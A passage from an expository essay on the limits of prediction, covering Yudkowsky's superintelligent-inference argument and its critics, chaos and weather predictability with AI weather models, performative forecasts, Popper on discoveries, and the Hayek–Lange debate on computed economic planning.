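In *That Alien Message* (2008), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a reasoner without these limits could get far more out of very little data than people expect. In his story, the stars begin to flicker in a code, sending a very intelligent human civilization about four million bits over a month and a half. After years of work, its scientists have two leading theories, that the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. Further messages arrive at ten-year intervals, and the scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

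Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit, because a new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability and provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve.

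Arithmetic supports him on that point. If a one-kilobyte program can express a law of physics, the law is one of about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and 8,000 perfectly informative bits would be enough to identify it. A webcam frame can contain many more bits than that.

In the best reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal questions whether those bits are informative about the right thing. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no visible attraction. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each one by roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a light breeze exerts a force billions of times stronger. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball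 and a delicate balance, shielded from the air.

The frames also fit many other explanations. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. The apple and grass pictures in titotal's post are computer graphics, rendered by code that uses neither Newton's law nor general relativity. Worlds with different laws can therefore produce the same frames, and no amount of thought about the frames will show which world produced them.

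Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be the favourite, whereas titotal argues against a stronger reading. Yudkowsky's ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It would therefore consider general relativity, but also so many rivals that this shows little. If several laws fit the frames equally well, their ranking depends on the preference for simplicity, which is an assumption the reasoner starts with. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so no real machine can carry it out in full.

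*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offers a more practical defence. One contributor argues that if machines such as a Cornell program and the robot scientist Adam can do simple science far faster than people, we should raise our estimate of what a superintelligence could learn from a falling apple. The argument is reasonable when applied to the speed of reasoning, but Adam runs its own laboratory experiments, so its success depends partly on getting new data.

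Yudkowsky is right that people infer far less than their data allow, so human performance shouldn't be treated as the ceiling. titotal is also right that even an ideal reasoner could do little to identify the true law of gravity from three frames of an apple. Yudkowsky's own story fits both conclusions. After years of brilliant thought, his scientists still have two rival theories, and the first 128 bits of the second message are enough to discredit one of them.

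### More thinking or new inputs

These cases suggest a practical test with two steps. The first is to give a forecaster more computing power, with its inputs fixed, and see whether its score on new questions improves. The second is to keep the computing power fixed and add an input. For an AI system, both looking something up and training on more data count as adding an input.

| Case | More thinking, same inputs | A new input |
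|---|---|---|
| Best move in chess | Improves the choice | None is missing |
| Suit of a face-down card | No gain after counting | Seeing the colour helps |
| Next pseudorandom bit | No feasible gain | The seed settles it |
| Rule 30 with h cells hidden | Loss falls to h bits | Each revealed cell removes one bit |

If a forecaster's score reliably improves with more thinking, the forecaster had not reached its limit. A score that stays flat is weaker evidence that it has. Scores stay flat for both the card and the pseudorandom bit, yet the card has irreducible error and the pseudorandom bit has practically none. Someone who has to bet today can treat them alike, but a better algorithm might one day predict the bit and still not the card.

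Performance can also stay flat, or the wrong method can look better, until the computing budget passes a threshold. In another experiment on rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out intermediate rows. Writing out the steps gave worse results with small budgets, but past a certain budget it suddenly became much better, probably because the networks had learned to run the rule itself. Anyone who stopped testing before that point would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the value of more computing.

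The other half of the test can also mislead. A forecaster's score may improve when someone gives it the prime factors of a number, even though it could have computed them from the number with enough computing power. An expert's summary of data the forecaster already has can improve the score in the same way, without adding any missing facts.

A flat curve is more convincing evidence of a limit when very different methods level off at the same score over a wide range of computing budgets. It is most convincing when an independent account explains what information is missing. In the hidden-cell experiment, the loss stopped falling at h bits, and the researchers knew they had hidden exactly h cells.

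## When the missing input is further decimal places

A forecaster who knows the laws of a system exactly and measures every part of it still lacks some inputs, because every measurement stops after some number of decimal places. The missing digits usually hardly matter, but in a *chaotic* system small errors grow exponentially until the outcome depends on digits that nobody measured.

Suppose a measurement of the starting state is wrong by a tiny amount δ. After a time t, the error in a chaotic system is typically about δe^(λt). The growth rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, which mathematicians define as the long-run average growth rate of an error that starts out vanishingly small:

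λ = lim (1/t) ln(error after time t ÷ δ), letting δ shrink to zero first and t grow afterwards

If the motion stays within bounds and λ is positive, the system is chaotic. A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. This happens at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ

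Since δ is inside the logarithm, measuring ten times more precisely always extends the horizon by the same amount of time, ln(10)/λ. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) calls these "logarithmic returns" and argues from them that even a superintelligence would face limits. Computer speed does not appear in the formula. A forecaster needs enough computing power to simulate events faster than they unfold, without adding rounding errors, but more than that does not extend the horizon.

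### One binary digit per step

The simplest example is the *doubling map*, which repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Any error doubles at each step, so λ is ln 2 per step.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part then deletes the leading digit, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Each step therefore uses up one binary digit of the starting number. Ten decimal digits are equivalent to about 33 binary digits, which matches the formula's result of about 33.2 steps for T when δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and Δ = 1.

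Suppose the forecaster must predict whether the number will be above or below one half after a given number of steps. For about 33 steps the forecaster can be certain, with a Brier score of zero. After that, if the unmeasured digits are like coin flips, the best forecast is 50% and the score is 0.25. Staying certain for another 33 steps requires ten more decimal digits, however fast the computer is.

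The standard computer number format holds 53 binary digits, so a program that repeats the doubling step runs out of digits after a little over 50 steps. It then reaches exactly zero and stays there, whereas the exact sequence from almost every real starting number would never settle. A program that uses longer numbers can continue, but someone has to supply the extra digits.

### A ball among bumpers

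The same calculation works for a pinball. Imagine a frictionless table with round, fixed bumpers, where the radii of the ball and a bumper add up to R = 4 centimetres and the ball travels L = 18 centimetres between bounces. If the ball arrives a small distance δ to one side of its expected path, it hits the bumper at a point where the surface has turned by an angle of about δ/R. The rebound turns by twice that angle. By the next bumper, the ball is off course by about

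δ(1 + 2L/R) = 10δ

Each bounce therefore removes about one decimal digit of accuracy (more if the ball strikes at a glancing angle). If the prediction fails once the error reaches a centimetre, a starting position accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets us predict two bounces, and one accurate to the width of an atom lets us predict about eight.

To predict the ball's position after several bounces, the forecaster also has to know where people in the room are standing. The gravity of a 70-kilogram spectator two metres to one side moves a ball travelling at a metre per second by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres before it reaches the first bumper. Nine bounces later, the displacement has grown to about two centimetres.

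Quantum mechanics sets a limit even for a forecaster who accounts for the spectators. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that nobody can know both the position and the speed of the ball exactly. For an 80-gram ball, the best compromise leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first bumper, which grows to a centimetre in about 15 bounces, or less than three seconds. (A player can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the ball away from the bumpers, as a commenter observes in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*.)

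### Lorenz and the two-week limit

Quantum effects aside, better measurement can extend the prediction horizon of the pinball or the doubling map as far as anyone likes. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurement can extend the atmosphere's horizon only up to a limit.

His argument, which *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) reviews, starts from the fact that a turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes. An error in the small eddies spoils the forecast of eddies twice as large after roughly the time a small eddy takes to turn over. That time depends on how the fluid's energy is spread over the different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (the inverse of size) is proportional to k⁻ⁿ, the turnover time is proportional to k^((n−3)/2). In three-dimensional turbulence n is about 5/3, so halving the size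 of an eddy cuts its turnover time to 63%. If the largest eddies take a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after about

τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ

Observing ever smaller eddies adds ever smaller terms to this sum, and the total never exceeds 2.7τ. With n = 3, every term would be equal and the horizon would have no limit. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that the real atmosphere's energy follows n = 3 at large scales and changes to n = 5/3 at scales of a few hundred kilometres. The case for a finite horizon therefore depends on how quickly errors pass from the small scales to the large ones.

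*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) develops a more general version, in which small errors grow faster than large ones. If an error of size δ grows at the rate aδ^(−σ), with a and σ positive, the horizon becomes

T = (Δ^σ − δ^σ)/(aσ)

Even as δ shrinks to zero, T stays below Δ^σ/(aσ). Many meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to the starting state. Lorenz argued for the limit but did not prove it from the equations of fluid motion. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* described proving or refuting it as a problem worth one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes.

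The usual two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than this argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. Estimates from later models are similar or somewhat longer. One study found that cutting today's starting errors by a factor of ten would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days, while experiments with finer models gave 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

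Selz and Craig tested the limit in ICON, a physics-based German weather model. They ran groups of five simulations whose starting conditions differed by amounts ranging from 100% down to 0.1% of today's uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. They then measured how long each group took to spread out to a quarter of the maximum. Reducing the starting differences to about 10% steadily lengthened that time. Further reductions added less and less, and the time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A different threshold would give a different number, so published limits disagree partly because researchers define a useful forecast differently.

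### Starting states found in hindsight

Researchers can now also study this limit with neural networks. Forecasting models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are trained on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

Vonich and Hakim used the weather model GraphCast to look for starting states that would have produced much better forecasts. For 732 start times in 2020, they ran the model, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast to 14 days. On average, the adjusted starting states cut the error at day ten by 86%, and even the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the start times, they extended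 the fitting to 32 days. Those forecasts had practical skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least that long, and that fast-growing small-scale errors may have little effect on them. But no one could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to help choose the starting states. They say they have no way of finding such states in advance.

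Someone who watches the doubling map for a hundred steps, noting only whether each number is above or below one half, learns the first hundred binary digits of the starting number. A starting number can also be chosen to reproduce any sequence of a hundred coin flips, but that is not evidence that coin flips are predictable. Fitting GraphCast's starting values allowed much less freedom, since they amounted to only about 1.6% of the values in the longest sequence to be matched. Its success is therefore evidence of real structure, though neighbouring weather values are so closely related that the test was less demanding than this percentage suggests.

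Nearly all the reported 33 days also fall inside the 32-day period used for fitting. The starting states fitted to only 14 days are a better test of prediction beyond the fitting period. Their advantage over ordinary forecasts disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after the fitting stopped. We would expect roughly the same from a forecast that began on day 14 from an unusually accurate state, so the result is fairly consistent with the conventional limit.

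Another difficulty is that the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted a small part of the model instead. Over ten days and 36 start dates, this cut GraphCast's error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Correcting the model separately for each day cut the error by 87%.

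Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this check, the adjusted start alone improved GraphCast's forecasts of a standard pressure pattern by 31% instead of 79%, while Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast. They now say their results make it less certain that the 30-day fits are evidence of a longer natural limit, and they leave open where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins.

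### Forecasting without the butterfly

A model that leaves out the rapid growth of small errors cannot show whether that growth limits prediction. *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports a first test of Pangu-Weather, in which tiny errors grew no faster than large ones. This result wrongly suggested that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

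Selz and Craig's 2026 study compared six AI models with ICON, using sets of runs whose starting conditions differed by only 0.1% of today's uncertainty. In the finest version of ICON, the energy in the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. No AI model reproduced this behaviour consistently. Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, again showed no limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. GraphCast seemed to have a limit of about 15 days, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise, and it changed to 17 days when they moved the model from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor. In two other models, the rapid early growth of differences disappeared on an ordinary processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar weakness in four models built to produce a range of possible forecasts.

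Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the cause is *coarse-graining*, the removal of small or fast details from the training data. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. With all the detail, the networks showed rapid error growth like the real system's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on the coarsest data. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. Its version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version showed butterfly-like growth and stayed skilful for only 2.0. (The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.)

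Extra detail cannot worsen the best possible forecast score, so the detailed networks did worse than the coarse ones because of approximation error. The coarse networks only had to learn the average effect of the fast variables, which is easier than following each one.

Slow error growth inside a model is also, by itself, weak evidence about the atmosphere. A program that always forecasts the average weather for the date has no error growth, because changing today's measurements never changes its forecast. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more, and their case is stronger for now because those models represent the process in dispute. But agreement among the physics-based models on a limit is not a direct measurement of the atmosphere. The dispute matters less for everyday forecasting, because today's starting errors are large enough to grow in the ordinary way, which the AI models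 reproduce well.

### Easier questions about the same system

People often predict chaotic systems successfully despite these limits. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) give the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet a short formula relates the air's pressure to its temperature and volume. They also cite Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, in which coarse-graining made even the irreducible rule 110 fairly predictable.

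The objection is correct, and it means that the accuracy ceiling depends on which question is asked about a system. In the doubling map, someone who knows the starting number to ten decimal digits cannot predict whether it will be above one half at step 1,000, because that depends on the unmeasured digits. But if those digits behave like coin flips, they barely affect how often the number is above one half, and the share over the next 10,000 steps will be between 49% and 51% with about 95% probability.

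Weather works the same way. A forecast of rain in Paris on a particular day ten years from now can't do better than the usual frequency of rain for that date, adjusted for any change in climate. Yet July will almost certainly be warmer there than January, because the seasons depend on the Earth's tilt and orbit. Slow patterns in the oceans and the upper atmosphere fall between these extremes and can be predicted further ahead than individual storms. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) therefore argues that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere and not to its slower parts. It cites the GraphCast results in support, but those results relied on hindsight, so they are weak evidence of what a real forecast could achieve.

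More computation can help with these broader questions. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model that learned to forecast weeks ahead by training on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. Once adjusted to real conditions, it was about as skilful as the long-range system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The simulated years contained no new observations, so the gain came from making better use of what the simulating model had already learned.

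Properties of a whole run can be as hard to predict as individual steps. For example, the doubling map's number could be above one half an odd or an even number of times in those 10,000 steps, and the best forecast is still 50% for each, as it was for the parity vote. Averages can be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems settle into quite different long-run patterns depending on how they start, while in others the averages drift unpredictably. In the first kind, an unmeasured digit of the starting value can determine which average the system ends up with.

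## Inputs that do not exist yet: reactions, discoveries and prices

In human affairs, the fact that decides an outcome often does not exist yet when the forecaster makes the prediction. Voters cannot react to a forecast until someone publishes it, and an experiment has no result until a laboratory runs it. Weather forecasts lack a different kind of information, because the exact values of today's weather already exist, even though nobody can measure them to every decimal place.

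### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon separately, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction can still come true after people react to it.

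Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast showed a tie. For every two points by which the forecast puts her above 50%, one point of her support drifts to the underdog. If the pollster publishes p, the result is

R(p) = 0.60 − 0.5(p − 0.50)

Suppose voters react to a pollster's published forecast of a candidate's vote share. If she publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%, and if she publishes 55%, the candidate gets 57.5%. A forecast of 56.7% would be correct, because the candidate would then get 56.7%.

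A forecast like this exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As p goes from 0 to 1, the difference R(p) − p therefore starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower, and a continuous function can't do that without equalling zero somewhere. (Votes come in whole numbers, so real results do move in small jumps, but in a large electorate they are too small to matter.)

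Without continuity, there may be no correct public forecast. A contrary diner might order soup whenever a friend predicts salad, and salad whenever the friend predicts soup. A friend who knew the diner perfectly could write down the right prediction and hide it, but any prediction the friend announced would be wrong. Laplace's demon would have the same problem, even with all the facts and unlimited computing power. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

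### Learning how people will react

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 argument requires the forecaster to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the voters in the example trusted the pollster less and reacted half as strongly, the forecast that comes true would be 58%. Once R is known, repeatedly halving the range of possible answers gives the forecast to within one part in a million after twenty steps. Learning R is harder, because past data may contain nothing about how people react to a new kind of forecast.

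Repeated forecasts can supply the missing data. A pollster who publishes each result as the next forecast would go from 60% to 55%, then 57.5%, then 56.25%, approaching 56.7%, the forecast that would come true. If the voters reacted three times as strongly, the forecast that would come true would be 54%, but the same procedure would go from 60% to 45%, then 67.5%, then 33.75%, moving further from 54% each time.

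If R is a straight line, there is a shortcut to the forecast that comes true. Lowering the forecast from 60% to 45% raised the result from 45% to 67.5%, so each point added to the forecast lowers the result by 1.5 points, and the two are equal at 54%. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a version of this for machine-learning models, in which two rounds of retraining show how strongly the model influences its own data. The shortcut is useful for traffic forecasts, which come out every day, but a pollster can't use it because it requires seeing the results of two trial forecasts first, and each election is held only once.

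Reactions can also make any one of several conflicting forecasts come true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors who rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to are trackers. If depositors fully believe the forecaster, either "there will be a run on the bank" or "there will be no run" can be a correct public forecast. A correct private forecast may be impossible, because the facts before the announcement don't settle whether there will be a run.

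### Accuracy by steering

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which developers fit a model to data and using the model then changes the data. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when the model's influence on the data is small enough and the loss function is well-behaved.

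Hardt's 2026 paper deals with strong influence. In one of his examples, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Average watch time is αs + βf, where s is the video's quality, f is the prediction, and α and β measure how much each matters. When β is more than 1, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty of size δ for large predictions, which changes the update to

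new prediction = (αs + βf)/(1 + δ)

If 0 < β < 1 + δ, the predictions converge to αs/(1 + δ − β). They are proportional to quality, however strong the model's influence was relative to that of quality. The predictions therefore rank the videos correctly but get the watch times wrong. With δ = 1, for example, every prediction ends up at half the average watch time that results from it. Hardt recognises this difference and shows how to correct for it, except when β = 1.

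Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to make forecasts that are at least calibrated, even if outcomes respond to them in sudden jumps. The forecasts may have to be partly random. An algorithm can find them with little computing power, but it has to observe how outcomes respond over many rounds of forecasting. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

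Calibration can be of very little value when the forecast affects the event's probability. In Perdomo's example, the probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but someone who alternates at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average and can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration. That forecaster's Brier score is about 0.25, the worst available. Someone who always forecasts 0% scores 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time.

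The earlier split of the Brier score explains the difference. If the forecaster announces q, the event has probability R(q), and the expected score is

R(q)(1 − R(q)) + (R(q) − q)²

When a forecast has no influence on the event, the first term is fixed and only the second depends on the forecaster. Here both depend on q. The forecasts of 50% and 0% each miss the true probability by one percentage point, so both have an approximation error of 0.0001. Almost all of the difference in score comes from the first term, which the forecaster can now reduce because their forecast can make the event more or less certain.

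Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. Influential forecasters may therefore score well because of their power rather than their foresight. This also changes what the accuracy ceiling means, because the best possible score now depends on both what forecasters know and how far they can move the outcome.

Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic. A public forecast can come true when people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast and the forecaster knows those reactions or can learn them through repetition. Keeping a forecast private avoids the problem. But more computing power can't reveal how people will respond to the first announcement of its kind.

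### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that discoveries made the course of history unpredictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he opposed the idea that social science could find laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future. The core of his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
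2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper defended the second by arguing that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next century's physics in full today would already know it, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

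That reasoning is sound for the full content of a discovery, but people can predict other things about it. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an unknown element resembling silicon, with an atomic weight of about 72. Chemists found the element, now called germanium, in 1886, and its atomic weight is 72.6. The pace of progress can be predictable too. In 1975 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would double about every two years. This remained roughly true for decades, although nobody in 1975 could have designed the later chips.

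Forecasters can even estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing what it will be. If a field has averaged one major discovery every five years, arriving at random, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 86%. This assumes the rate won't change. The past rate is still evidence, but the estimate is less trustworthy for distant decades because, as a defender of Popper could object, future discoveries might change the rate.

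The more serious difficulty is that people who know a discovery will come can still predict little about its effects. Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population growth would outrun the food supply. A contemporary could have predicted that farming methods would improve, but not by how much. The size of the improvement depended partly on a way of turning nitrogen from the air into fertilizer, which Fritz Haber demonstrated more than a century later.

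The second premise is therefore too broad, and the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that history is unpredictable to the extent that it depends on the content of future discoveries. Popper accepted a limit of this kind and allowed that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. Some parts of the future depend little on new knowledge. The number of forty-year-olds in Japan in 2050, for example, depends mostly on births that have already happened.

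### Wiles and the missing proof

Some critics of long-range forecasting think that probabilities assigned to future discoveries are meaningless, and they cite the mathematician Andrew Wiles. He announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it contained a gap. On 19 September 1994 he was about to give up when he suddenly saw how to repair it. The critics say that Wiles had no idea how close he was to the solution, although nobody was in a better position to judge.

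However, one surprise is weak evidence against using probabilities to forecast discoveries. If mathematicians give each of ten hard problems a 10% chance of being solved this year, they should expect about one solution, to a problem they thought unlikely to be solved. Critics would need a long record of such forecasts doing no better than base rates to show that the forecasts are worthless.

The example also mixes up two questions. The first is whether the theorem is true. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and this follows from axioms that mathematicians had accepted long before 1994. In principle, a program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one until it found one that proved the theorem. No real computer could finish the search, but mathematicians already had all the inputs. They lacked the computation,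 so this was logical uncertainty.

The second question is when Wiles would find the repair. The answer depended on his state of mind and on what he happened to try next, neither of which can be derived from the axioms. Someone who secretly had a complete proof would have known that a repair was possible, but not that Wiles would see it that morning.

Nobody can deduce an experimental discovery from what is already known. The standard theory of particle physics does not determine the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists had to build a collider to measure it, and in 2012 they found a mass about 133 times that of the proton. Many important discoveries need both reasoning and experiment. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know which element could sustain one. Experiments in 1938 and 1939 showed that uranium could.

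A faster computer can speed up discoveries that follow from known facts, and it can help scientists choose their next experiment. But it can't determine the result of that experiment before someone runs it, unless existing knowledge implies the answer.

### Solving the economy's equations

A government that wants to plan an economy by computer faces a similar problem. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error, much as markets do. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that an electronic computer could now solve the economy's simultaneous equations in less than a second, and that the market could be seen as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

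In an economy that sells only bread, customers might want 100 − 10p loaves when a loaf's price is p, and bakers might supply 20 + 10p. Supply then equals demand at a price of 4, with 60 loaves sold. A real economy has millions of such equations, and each can contain many prices, but a big enough computer could solve them. Somebody must first supply the numbers in the equations, like the 100, the 20 and the two 10s here. Those numbers describe what people would do at every possible price, including prices that nobody has ever charged.

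Friedrich Hayek had raised this difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Sensors could now collect some of this information. Other knowledge is *tacit*, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. A planner might infer part of it by watching them work.

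Some of the data needed for prediction do not exist until people trade. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so its users economise without needing to know why. Before the price rose, a manufacturer may never have had a reason to find out whether another metal would work as well. In that case, nobody, including the manufacturer, knew how much tin the factory would use at twice the price.

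The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde applied the argument to machine learning in 2020. *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs* (Van Den Hauwe, 2023) quotes a passage in which he grants that machine learning might one day solve the planner's calculation and process the data fast enough. But he objects that, without a market, people have no incentive to reveal what they know or to create new information by starting businesses.

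Van Den Hauwe goes much further and claims that no machine could ever be an entrepreneur. He relies partly on the *No Free Lunch* theorem, under which no search method beats every other on average over all possible problems. But that average includes countless problems with no pattern, so the theorem doesn't show that machines must fail at problems in real economies. If it did, it would also show that human entrepreneurs must fail. And a machine that ran a shop and tracked its sales would collect new inputs, as a human shopkeeper does.

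### Sunstein on AI and planning

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has revived Hayek's argument in a working paper on AI, which The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises. He sees the debates about central planning and AI as the same debate, and argues that AI will struggle with the same predictions as planners did because it also lacks the necessary data. For example, he argues that AI will struggle to predict whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on childhood experiences or the weather that morning, and he makes a similar case about individual lives in general.

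Sunstein concedes that AI can sometimes forecast better than people, and that with rich enough data it might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. Those ranges may narrow as AI improves, though he thinks some will never narrow much. He also says that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events.

His argument is strongest where no one can obtain the data. According to The Regulatory Review, he thinks the necessary data are practically impossible "to collect or process", but collecting and processing are separate problems. Better computers make data easier to process, while collecting data requires measurement or someone's cooperation, and is impossible when the facts do not exist yet.

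The love affair is also a poor example for planning, because planners usually need to know totals. A planner can forecast total bread sales from past sales without knowing which households will buy a loaf, just as a forecaster can predict some averages of a chaotic system but not its individual steps. Past sales are a much weaker guide to demand for a product that nobody has seen. They can also mislead a planner who changes a policy, because people adapt to the change. The economist Robert Lucas made that objection to economic models in 1976.

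### The case for computed planning

The best modern reply to Hayek relies on data from workplaces as well as computing power. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell propose that workplaces electronically report the inputs needed to make each product. Most products use only a small fraction of the others as direct inputs, so most entries in the resulting table are zero and the calculation is far easier than the table's size suggests.

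Their planners would also learn from shoppers. Shops would set the price of each consumer good at the level where supply matches demand, and the planners would compare that price with the labour needed to make the good. They would increase production if the price was above the labour cost and cut production if it was below. This meets part of Hayek's objection, because the planners can respond to what people buy without having to know in advance what they will want.

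Supporters of planning also point to large companies. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that firms such as Walmart and Amazon already plan internally on an enormous scale. These firms are good evidence that planners can coordinate many warehouses and suppliers when they have current data. They are weaker evidence about a whole economy, because they buy from outside suppliers at market prices and can watch what their competitors try. A fully planned economy would have no market to provide these inputs.

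Lange was therefore right that computers could take over much of the calculation, but Hayek's main objection was never about calculation. Cockshott and Cottrell accept in practice that some of the inputs have to come from people's real choices. The remaining dispute is whether a planned system would give people enough reason to report honestly and try new products, which depends on how its institutions work rather than on the speed of its computers.

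## When nobody can give the odds or list the outcomes

A planner who doesn't know next year's bread sales at least knows which figures are missing, and can roughly estimate the odds from past sales. People often have to decide with less information than that. A government that sets rules for a new technology may not know how fast it will spread or what it will replace, and the government's advisers may disagree about which effects matter.

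### Knight and the manufacturer

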